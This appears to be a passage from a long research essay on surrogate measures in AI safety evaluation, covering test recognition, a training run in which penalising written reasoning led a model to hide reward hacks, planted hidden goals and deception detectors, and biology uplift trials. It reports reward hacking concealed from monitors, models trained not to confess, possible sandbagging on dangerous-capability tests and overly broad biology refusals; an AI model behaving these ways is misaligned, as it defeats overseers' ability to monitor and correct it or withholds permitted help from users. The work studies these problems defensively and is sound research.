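The model had this suspicion in nearly a tenth of real conversations, more often than in two of the four safety tests. If the model mentioned every such suspicion, p − q for HarmBench would be 4.5 points. If suspicion then made the model 30 points less likely to comply with a harmful request, the test would understate compliance by about 1.4 points. Using the 14 per cent figure alone would have given a bias three times as large.

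This gives some support to Anthropic's second explanation for Opus 4.6, that a model considers whether it is being tested as part of how it handles suspicious requests from any source. The support is limited because this is a different model, and because counting mentions misses cases where a model recognises a test without saying so. WildChat's anonymous users also try to trick chatbots more than most people do, so q is probably lower for an office assistant. A developer could repeat the measurement on its own product's logs, using only conversations in which real users attempted misuse.

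### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

All these methods depend to some extent on the written reasoning, which is informative only if training has not taught the model to leave things out of it. In October 2026 Google described a case where training had taught a model to do this. Developers often penalise reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task. In one training run, the penalty accidentally covered the model's reasoning as well as its solutions. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

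During training, terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. A developer who monitored only the reasoning would have thought that the penalty was working.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that shortcuts increased by 26 per cent, as the features associated with them did. The model would have mentioned about 89 of the first 100 and about 80 of the later 126. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen about fourfold, from 11 to 46. Mentioned shortcuts would have fallen by only a tenth, while hacking terms fell by 61 per cent, so the count of terms would have overstated the decline even in mentioned shortcuts. The model may have discussed each one more briefly or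 in other words.

In a comparable Google run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This negative control is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but it does not show that the penalty caused the increase in hacking, which might have happened in training anyway. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, present the case as a reason for Google's policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

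Google's penalty and the training against covert actions share a causal structure. Let Z be the intervention, S the surrogate and T the target outcome, as before. Let D be the model's disposition to misbehave, and let B be something that affects only the surrogate:

$$Z \to D \to S \text{ and } T, \qquad Z \to B \to S$$

| | Training against covert actions | Penalty on reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate (S) | covert actions in tests | mentions of shortcuts |
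| Target outcome (T) | covert actions in real use | shortcuts taken |
| Bypass (B) | recognition of tests | leaving shortcuts out of the reasoning |

The developer wants the first path, in which training changes the disposition and so improves both S and T. The second path improves only S. If T gets worse for some other reason, as it did in Google's run, the result is a surrogate paradox. Torcetrapib had the opposite fault to the second path, since its side effect affected the outcome without acting through cholesterol.

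The bypass is much easier to measure in Google's case than in that of Schoen and colleagues. Google could inspect the finished solutions for signs of a shortcut, whatever the model had written, so it could measure T without relying on S. Schoen and colleagues had no comparable record of covert actions in real use. They had to estimate the bypass by editing the model's reasoning, which works only while that reasoning is candid. A penalty like Google's, applied to mentions of testing, would remove that evidence too. The count of mentions would fall, as it did between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. That fall does not show that anyone penalised such mentions, but researchers could not detect such a penalty from the count alone.

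## Substitute models: planted faults and open models

If a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, evaluators need other ways to find its faults, such as reading its activations or questioning it at length. To learn how well such a method works, they would ideally try it on many models whose faults arose in ordinary training, and on others known to be sound. Nobody has a verified collection of such models, so researchers train a fault into a model on purpose and check whether the method finds it. The whole model is a surrogate, and the target outcome is how often the method would find natural faults.

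### Why researchers plant faults

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, give two reasons for planting faults: the truth about a natural fault is often unknown, and other differences between models are hard to control. Like many researchers, they call the altered models "model organisms", after the species that biologists study because they are easier to experiment on than people. One example is the model that Hua and colleagues trained to use type hints only in tests.

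Reliable labels are especially scarce for deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that strategic deception requires an attempt to cause a false belief, which is hard to establish from behaviour. A dog that whines to be let out and then plays in the garden may have learned only that whining opens the door. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may do so by reflex, without aiming to mislead them. Asking a model to play a role doesn't solve the problem either. When Gemini 2.5 Pro played a guard who had to hide a security breach from the President, it added descriptions of its own posture and expression, as if writing fiction.

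Researchers who plant a fault know what they trained the model to do, but Smith and colleagues point out that its beliefs and motives remain as uncertain as before. The experiment also needs a control model, with similar training but no fault. Otherwise a method could succeed just by detecting that the model was fine-tuned.

### Audits and lie detectors

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. Many of the models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to confess, using either a milder or a stricter method. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

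An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each target model and made ten guesses about its fault, succeeding if any guess was right. With chat access alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent. It used another model to write many fragments of text, which the target then continued outside the chat format. Steering the target towards honesty lowered the rate to 22.3 per cent, partly because steered models claimed faults they didn't have. Since every model in the benchmark has a fault, these rates do not measure how often the investigator would report a fault in a model that has none.

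In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) did use controls. They trained five pairs of models from Qwen3-8B. One model in each pair had a bad habit, such as ignoring dangers the user had mentioned, but only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review its replies. The control received the same prompts and always behaved well. Ten attacks, such as writing the start of the model's answer for it, produced the bad behaviour equally often in both.

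The researchers then fine-tuned both models on 450 blatant examples of the habit, updating only a small random share of the parameters. They expected a model that already had the habit to need less training to show it everywhere. When they updated 5 per cent of the parameters, the faulty model picked up the habit faster than its control in all five pairs.

The faulty models had originally trained on twice as many examples as the controls, which could also explain the difference in results. A second comparison makes that less likely. When the researchers trained each faulty model on all five habits, four of the five models learned their own habit much more readily than the other four. But an auditor has to guess the habit in advance to use the method, and Kane and colleagues do not establish how often it would miss a fault or raise a false alarm.

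A third experiment, reported in *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), tested lie detection. The researchers had two models deny having the same hidden goal. Only one model had the goal, so its denials were lies and the other model's were true, but nobody could tell them apart by reading them. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, on about 153,000 other conversations. Given a random lie and a random honest denial, the probe scored the lie higher 99.5 per cent of the time. At a threshold set on data like its training data, it caught 94 per cent of the lies and flagged 3 per cent of the honest denials.

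Some general difference between the two models could produce this result, but probes also separated conversations about a model's true goal from conversations about other goals, scoring up to 99.7 per cent. This is strong evidence that a probe can detect information that the text does not contain, at least when researchers put that information into the model by fine-tuning.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

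Planting a fault usually means training on a large amount of text about one subject, and this may make the fault unusually easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested 33 planted models. They ran 10,000 ordinary texts, unrelated to the fault, through each model and through the version from before planting. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference in activations,

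$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{i}\left[h_j^{\text{planted}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x_i)\right]$$

where h_j(x_i) is the activation at token j of text x_i. Translated into words, the difference often named the subject of the training data. Adding it to the model's activations had an even plainer effect: one model, trained on false facts about baking, answered a request for a joke with a baking method.

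An AI investigator that received these results and could ask five questions identified the general subject of the training for 91 per cent of the models. An investigator with 50 questions and no access to activations did so for 39 per cent. The researchers could still read the traces when they compared the planted model with a version from before its chat training, although those two versions also differ in many other ways.

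Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. If every training text concerns baking, a model can lower its loss by always leaning towards baking. To test this, they replaced the planted model's activations with the original model's along the direction in which the two differed. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the planting data, and two became better at predicting general text, which fits the explanation.

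Ordinary training data is more varied than the data used to plant a fault. The researchers found little or no trace after broad chat training, and they could remove most of the trace by mixing unrelated text into the planting data. Adding one unrelated text for every ten about the fault weakened the trace a lot, though one model then learned the false facts less well. A method that depends on these traces could therefore detect planted faults very well and find almost none of the faults that arise in ordinary training.

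### One fault planted in several ways

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, examined how much the result depends on how a fault is planted. They trained models of about 1 billion parameters to have one of three harmless quirks, such as favouring Italian food, and planted each quirk in seven ways. They also adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, because a model that mentions Italian food in every reply is easier to catch however the quirk was planted.

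One detection method was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The researchers also trained "students", which learned a quirk by imitating the replies of a planted model built on a different base. The oracle's success rates were:

| How the model acquired the quirk | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
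| Imitating a model trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Imitating a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Changes to the original preference training | 10.8% |
| Imitating a model trained on preferences | 5.6% |

Preference training shows a model pairs of replies and teaches it to favour one. The 10.8 per cent row is the closest to natural development, because the researchers edited the data from a stage of the base model's own training instead of adding a stage afterwards. If natural faults resemble the ones in that row, the usual planted models make this detector look about four times as good as it is. But no single correction would work, because the order of the seven methods from easiest to hardest changed between quirks and between base models. Mixing in unrelated data was also less dependable than Minder and colleagues had found. In eight comparisons using the oracle, it made detection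 harder in two, made it easier in two and made little difference in four.

Planting can also make a fault harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 of these models and found that some had lost much of their ability to hold a conversation. Versions that had kept more of the original model's general knowledge were easier to read with the logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into words (rank correlation 0.76). When the researchers planted biases about patients in models that answer medical questions, the relationship varied. Models with a racial bias revealed more about it if they had kept more medical knowledge, while models with a gender bias revealed less if they had kept more conversational ability.

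Researchers can repair some of the damage, but a repair for one problem may cause another. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that mixing in innocuous data restored the consistency of models with a planted political bias. When Wang and colleagues mixed in chat data, however, the models' written reasoning became easier to distinguish from the original model's in all six comparisons. They prefer to blend the planted parameters with the original ones,

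$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{planted}}$$

In one model, q = 0.8 kept the bias at full strength while bringing other properties closer to those of the original model. The damage also depends on the stage of training. In *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), training on documents and demonstrations made a model's preferences less coherent, but the reinforcement learning that followed reduced coherence little further.

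The ranking of detection tools also depends on how the fault was planted. On AuditBench's document-trained models, the text-continuation tool succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs after the milder training against confession and 82.6 per cent after the stricter kind. Its overall rate of 58 per cent implies a rate of only about 31 per cent on the models trained on demonstrations. On the demonstration-trained models with the stricter training, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and the best improved on it by only 2.1 percentage points. A developer who had chosen a tool using the document-trained models would have gained almost nothing on this group. Sheshadri and colleagues warn against benchmarks that plant faults in only one way, since nobody knows which way best resembles a future model's faults.

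Kane and colleagues' method did distinguish seven models of this difficult kind, all built on Qwen3-14B, from the original Qwen3-14B. But they supplied examples of a behaviour related to each fault, whereas AuditBench's investigator had to find the fault unaided. The original model is also a weaker control than a model given similar fine-tuning without the fault.

The effect of a treatment also depends on the fault. Africa and Mani took 108 models with planted faults and used seven methods to train them to be more consistent with themselves. This generally reduced reward hacking but increased sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users who are wrong. A team that had planted only reward hacking would have concluded that the treatment was safe.

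### When failure on a planted fault is informative

Defenders of planted faults can reply that a test may expose a bad method even if passing it does not prove that a method works. *Did you lie?* (2026), which tries lie detectors on 13 models with planted faults, takes roughly this view. It presents its tests as useful for improving detectors and finding how they fail, but notes that the tests include no models trained to evade the detector.

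Let d_P be the share of planted faults that a method detects, and d_N the share of natural faults. The reply works if planting makes faults no harder to find, so that

$$d_N \le d_P$$

A method that finds 20 per cent of planted faults would then find at most 20 per cent of natural ones, while one that finds 95 per cent of planted faults could find anywhere from none to 95 per cent of natural ones. This upper limit is plausible when the planting left readable traces and nobody trained the model to hide its fault. It is much less certain for AuditBench's strictest models or for student models that learned by imitation, because researchers deliberately made these hard to read. It can also fail if planting damaged the model.

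The kind of fault also matters. Smith and colleagues note that even a perfect detector of strategic deception might not respond to a reflex. If the detector misses the model that gives Alice wrong answers, there may be no strategic deception to detect.

A failure may also be specific to one version of a method. Cooney and colleagues found probes ineffective on models with hidden goals, but Hollinsworth and colleagues later succeeded in the same setting with more varied training data and larger probes. The earlier result was good evidence against the probes it tested, but not against probes in general. A failure on planted goals counts most against a sweeping claim. If a developer says that a method finds every hidden goal, a single miss disproves it, whether or not planted goals resemble natural ones.

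To show that a method works, researchers need at least some natural cases. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) proposes as test cases Chinese models that conceal facts about political subjects, which researchers can check elsewhere. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes detected lies of this kind in open models under pressure.

Kane and colleagues tried their method on a habit that nobody had planted in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which was claiming to have run code when it had not. An automated search had found prompts that triggered this habit, but none that made the model recommend hard drugs or lash out at users. When the researchers updated 5 per cent of the adjustable parameters, the model reached 64 per cent of the false-claims score that it reached when they updated all of them. For the other two behaviours, the figure was zero. This supports applying results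 from planted faults to natural ones, but only for faults that a prompt search can find. New detection methods are most needed for the faults that such a search misses, and no comparable test exists for those.

### Open models in place of closed ones

Researchers outside a company usually can't read the activations of its commercial models. They often study an open model instead and hope that the explanation also applies to the commercial one. The ideal test is the same analysis of the commercial model, which only its developer can run.

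Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured how far such explanations might transfer between eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. In their main test, models read a passage and answered a yes-or-no question about it. A model's log-odds for a prompt x are

$$\ell(x) = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

Deleting sentence i changes them by

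$$\Delta\ell_i = \ell(x) - \ell(x \text{ without } i)$$

which is the sentence's attribution. The researchers then defined agreement between two models at three levels:

- Observational agreement, or prediction fidelity, is the squared correlation between the models' log-odds across prompts.
- Causal agreement, or attribution fidelity, is the squared correlation between their attributions, so it is high if the same deletions affect both models in the same way.
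- Structural agreement, or mechanistic fidelity, compares internal measurements, such as how far a deletion moves the activations or how much attention (internal weighting) each sentence receives.

Two models can agree at the first level and disagree at the second. Suppose both have log-odds of 3. Deleting the first sentence lowers one model's log-odds to 0.5 and the other's to 2.8, while deleting the second sentence does the reverse. They give the same answer with the same confidence, but for different reasons. The median results across pairs of models were:

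| What the models might agree on | Squared correlation |
|---|---|
| Predictions | 0.72 |
| Attributions of sentences | 0.45 |
| Average attention (open models only) | 0.90 |
| Size of the internal change after a deletion (open models only) | 0.84 |
| Alignment of that change with the answer (open models only) | 0.20 |

Measurement noise does not explain the low figure for attributions, because repeated measurements of the same model had a squared correlation of at least 0.91. The last two rows suggest a better explanation. If Δz is the change in the final activations and v the direction that separates yes from no, then

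$$\Delta\ell = \lVert\Delta z\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert\,\cos(\Delta z, v)$$

Models mostly agree on the size of the change, but not on whether it points towards yes or no. They also agreed closely on attention, but attention barely predicted attributions, with a median squared correlation of about 0.002. These results therefore don't support an auditor in concluding that two models reason alike because their attention matches.

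The gap between predictions and attributions arises partly from pooling questions whose answer is yes with those whose answer is no, as in Schultzberg's example of two classes of product change. Two competent models both lean towards the correct answer, which creates a correlation across the pooled questions even if their finer judgements differ. Among questions whose correct answer was yes, the medians were 0.50 for predictions and 0.43 for attributions. Among those that both models also answered correctly, the order reversed, with medians of 0.21 for predictions and 0.56 for attributions. This restriction narrows the range of log-odds, which may itself lower the figure for predictions. The safest reading is that agreement in predictions does not imply agreement in attributions, or the reverse.

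An open model can still be a fair guide to some of a closed model's answers. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 14B to predict which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. In the third of prompts where one sentence gave the strongest support to the answer, Qwen picked the right sentence 82 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for a simple comparison of words and 29 per cent for random choice. In the other prompts, it was right only 47 per cent of the time. Qwen's confidence in its own answers did not help identify the prompts where it was reliable.

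These experiments cover questions with a fixed set of answers and the effects of deleting text. They don't show whether two models would share an internal mechanism for something like a hidden goal. Even the simpler comparison needs the closed model's probabilities, which some companies do not release. The researchers had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families for this reason, so an outside auditor could not use this check to test whether an open model is a good substitute for either.

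## Knowledge tests in place of real-world harm

Nobody may run the ideal test of whether a model helps people cause serious biological harm. It would mean giving the model to people who want to build a biological weapon and comparing them with similar people who have only the internet. Evaluators instead rely on a chain of surrogates, from quiz questions to supervised laboratory work on harmless tasks.

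### From quiz questions to laboratory work

The chain starts with multiple-choice tests such as WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Academics and consultants wrote its questions about biology, computer security and chemistry (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024, *The WMDP Benchmark*). They left out sensitive information and asked about knowledge that leads to, is closely related to or forms part of something hazardous. The original set had 4,157 questions. A later version, which *ICCU* (2026) uses to test an unlearning method, has 3,668, including 1,273 on biology.

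Expert troubleshooting tests are harder. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) asks about practical laboratory problems, and an answer is correct only if it identifies every true statement in a list. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test excludes explicitly hazardous material, and experts correctly answered 21.1 per cent of the text-only questions.

Neither kind of test involves a user. Uplift studies do: they compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet, first on written tasks and then in a laboratory. *BioTIER* (2026) likewise places applied tests closer to real-world uplift than tests of recall, and treats human studies as the direct test. But even a laboratory study is some way from the target outcome, and each step depends on an assumption:

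| Surrogate | What it measures | Assumption needed to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | whether a model recognises facts close to hazardous ones | it can also use those facts to solve problems |
| Expert troubleshooting | whether a model solves problems that experts have described | a novice could describe the problem and spot a bad answer |
| Uplift study on written tasks | whether people give better answers with a model | better answers lead to better laboratory work |
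| Uplift study in a laboratory | whether people do harmless work better with a model | the help would carry over to dangerous work without a supplied laboratory |

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran what was then the largest public trial of the last kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies, reports that two earlier ones had only eight and ten participants.

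The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. All of them received four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 to have access to models and 76 to have only the internet. The first group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The researchers blocked AI tools for the second group. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

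Participants first practised measuring small volumes of liquid. They then attempted four tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring an amount of RNA. Together the tasks imitate the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but the researchers kept them separate and used only non-pathogenic materials. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

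The preregistered primary outcome was success at all of the cell, DNA and virus tasks. Four people with models (5.2 per cent) and five without (6.6 per cent) achieved it. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The models might therefore have cut the completion rate by as much as three quarters or multiplied it by as much as 2.6.

Several secondary results favoured the models. In the cell task, 68.8 per cent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without (p = 0.059), and they succeeded about six days sooner. The test was one-sided, which makes a low p-value easier to reach, and the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks. Among the 128 people who attended regularly, the gap was wider and statistically significant: 79.7 per cent succeeded with models and 62.5 per cent without. But the groups were randomised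 before people decided whether to keep attending, so the regular attenders in each group may not be comparable.

On 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people with language models than without them also completed the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that language models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 per cent probability of some benefit. The researchers added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

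### Much larger gains on written questions

Models from the same period had looked far more helpful on written tests. The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) points out that OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, outscored 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices written and programming tasks from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5 to over 17 per cent. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4. The table sets some of these results beside those from the laboratory:

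| Task | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting questions (VCT) | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Questions about laboratory work with human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Virology design exercise, with the key paper supplied | 58.2% | 53.4% |
| Laboratory: keeping cells alive | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Laboratory: all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

On the VCT, novices with models even beat experts, who scored 22.2 per cent without them. The design exercise was the only one of the eight benchmarks that showed no gain. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because everyone received the paper the task was based on, so nobody had to search for it. If so, much of the benefit on the other benchmarks may have come from finding information. But the exercise is weak evidence for this, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused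 to help.

The two studies show that an intervention can have a large effect on the surrogate but little or no effect in the laboratory. But they provide only one data point for an analysis of trial-level surrogacy, because both tested nearly the same intervention, access to mid-2025 models.

### Why the laboratory result was so different

Low statistical power explains part of the gap. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them, but the tasks proved much harder. If the models had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the completion rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, a trial of this size would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. But low power cannot explain the whole gap, because a fivefold improvement like the one on the VCT lies well outside the trial's confidence interval.

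Another possibility is that novices lacked tacit skill, which people learn by practice and demonstration. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which fits this explanation. The pattern across tasks fits it less well. Hong and colleagues had expected the cell task to depend heavily on tacit skill, yet more than half of the control group managed it, and models seemed to help most there. Models did worse on DNA assembly, where some of the failure came from bad advice rather than a lack of tacit skill. They often supplied incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models submitted their first request for materials sooner, but were no quicker to request the right ones.

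An expert might have noticed the bad advice. Novices may also have failed to use the models well, since 40 per cent of those with access never uploaded an image. Zhang and colleagues found something similar on written tasks, where models alone often did better than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, for example, the models scored 49.2 per cent and the assisted novices 25.3 per cent.

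Hong and colleagues found no clear link between heavier use of models and success with cells, and they take this as evidence against a simple relationship between use and benefit. This evidence is weak because struggling participants may have asked for more help, and because the interval for the odds ratio was wide, from 0.71 to 2.73.

The primary result is also compatible with the models having had no effect on completion of the full sequence, though the faster progress and the result for cells make a modest benefit more likely than none. The trial gives good reason to doubt that mid-2025 models made novices several times more capable in a laboratory, but it does little to rule out a doubling.

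### Chains of proxies in other safety tests

Scores in areas other than biology can also be several steps away from harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and describe a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure, in which researchers turn an abstract idea such as safety into prompts and then reduce the model's responses to a number. They found that 143 of the benchmarks tested only single exchanges with a model, and 79 based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard. They coded the benchmarks by hand and describe the counts as indicative.

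A chain can be weak even if every link is fairly strong. Suppose each surrogate in the chain from quiz questions to harm has a correlation of 0.8 with the next, and depends on the earlier ones only through its neighbour. After four links, the correlation is

$$0.8^4 \approx 0.41$$

The first test then accounts for only about 17 per cent of the variation in the target outcome.

Yu and colleagues suggest bringing scores closer to real exposure by multiplying a model's failure rate by how often people make the kind of request being tested. One model they examined refused 97.8 per cent of test requests about self-harm and 95.1 per cent of hateful ones. After adjusting for how common each kind is in real conversations, they estimated about 1 failure per 100,000 messages for self-harm and about 7 for hateful requests. This assumes that real requests are as easy to refuse as test prompts. For biological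 weapons, the adjustment would also miss the main concern, because attempts are very rare and a single success could be catastrophic. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity.

The last link, from laboratory skill to real outbreaks, has been forecast but not measured. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would consider a human-caused outbreak twice as likely if a repeat of the trial showed a fivefold uplift. Such forecasts should be treated with caution. For the trial itself, experts and skilled forecasters had predicted completion rates of 12 per cent without models and 27 per cent with them.

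### Ruling danger out with a weak test

A low WMDP score can be more informative about danger than a high one. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse. But a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the many steps needed to make a weapon.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous. Nearly all dangerous models need the knowledge in the test, so 99 of them pass, but so do 540 of the 900 harmless ones. The results are:

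| Test result | Models | Dangerous models | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 361 | 1 | 0.3% |
| Pass | 639 | 99 | 15% |

Failing the test lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 10 per cent to 0.3 per cent, while passing raises it only to 15 per cent. If models improve until 99 per cent of the harmless ones pass too, passing leaves the probability at 10 per cent, and hardly any model fails. METR describes this change in biology, where companies could once help to rule out risk by showing that their models did worse than experts on such tests, but models now beat experts on most of them.

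The reasoning works only if dangerous models almost never fail the test. But a dangerous model might, for example, refuse to answer, or recognise the test and do badly on purpose. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) mentions this as a possible explanation for a dip in Claude Opus 4.6's uplift results.

Unlearning creates a similar problem. Li and colleagues released WMDP both to measure hazardous knowledge and to serve as a target for methods that remove it. But a low score after unlearning may mean only that the knowledge is suppressed rather than removed, as in some of the *Deep Ignorance* models.

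### Thresholds for newer models

The null result covers only mid-2025 models, not those of late 2026. In a record of trials, each new model is a new intervention, and METR notes that four frontier models came out while this trial was running. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* lists VCT scores of about 30 per cent for a model from 2024 and 52 per cent for one from 2026. Higher scores do not prove that novices would now succeed in a laboratory, since the VCT predicted this poorly in 2025. But wrong DNA sequences were one of the main obstacles in the trial, and Hong and colleagues point out that newer specialised biology tools make fewer such errors. Users are also likely to get better at asking for help.

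Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines the two thresholds Anthropic uses to judge its models' chemical and biological weapons capabilities. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview by combining experts' attempts to obtain dangerous help, two uplift trials and automated tests, rather than relying on any single test. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of that system card, reports that the model had reached the top of many concrete tests. It adds that Anthropic's policy had moved from fixed pass-or-fail thresholds towards an overall assessment of risk.

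The judgements became harder during 2026. In June, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 above CB-1 and below CB-2, but called the conclusion that it was below CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic thought the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 would give limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, though with some uncertainty. In September it again placed its strongest model, Mythos 5.1, between the two thresholds, "with some uncertainty".

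Combining surrogates is better than relying on one, because their weaknesses differ. An expert reviewing a plan may notice a fatal error that a quiz would never reveal, and an uplift trial includes the user's mistakes. But several surrogates can share a fault. If a model hides its abilities whenever it recognises a test, every part of the assessment may look reassuring. Without a record of real attacks, nobody can calculate how much weight to give each kind of evidence.

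METR proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year to check the faster tests that companies use between trials. Hong and colleagues' trial cost $1.9 million, less than one of the leading biology benchmarks, and most of that was a fixed cost, so adding another model would be fairly simple. A series of such trials would begin to supply the missing evidence on trial-level surrogacy. Collecting enough data points would take years, and the relationship might change in the meantime as models and users improve.

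### False reassurance and false alarm

How much evidence a developer needs depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, C_miss the cost of releasing a dangerous model without safeguards, and C_alarm the cost of restricting a harmless one. If safeguards would prevent the harm, they are worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{alarm}}}{C_{\text{alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

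If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should apply safeguards whenever p exceeds about 1 per cent. In the earlier example, the developer should therefore apply them to every model that passes the test, although 85 per cent of those models are harmless.

Anthropic used similar reasoning in 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out dangerous uplift, according to a summary of the model's *System card*. The later null result in the laboratory trial, where participants also had Opus 4, does not make that decision a mistake. Anthropic had to decide before those results existed, and the trial's upper limit still allowed a considerable benefit.

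An ordinary significance test assumes there is no effect unless the data show otherwise. Hong and colleagues' test limited the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, but had a 64 per cent chance of missing a doubling of the odds. For a safety decision, the upper end of the confidence interval is more useful than the p-value, because it shows how large an effect the trial could not rule out.

False alarms still do harm, because safeguards that block questions about pathogens also hinder students, doctors and vaccine researchers. Mowshowitz complains in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions caused Fable 5 to hand the user over to a weaker model. Anthropic reduces this problem for some users by offering vetted organisations Mythos, a version with looser restrictions. METR adds that developers who build safeguards early have time to make them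 block fewer harmless questions.

The balance also depends on whether a developer can correct a mistake. If a later trial shows that a closed model is more dangerous than it seemed, its developer can tighten the safeguards within days. A developer who has published a model's parameters cannot recall them, so a weak surrogate may be good enough for a closed release but not for an open one.
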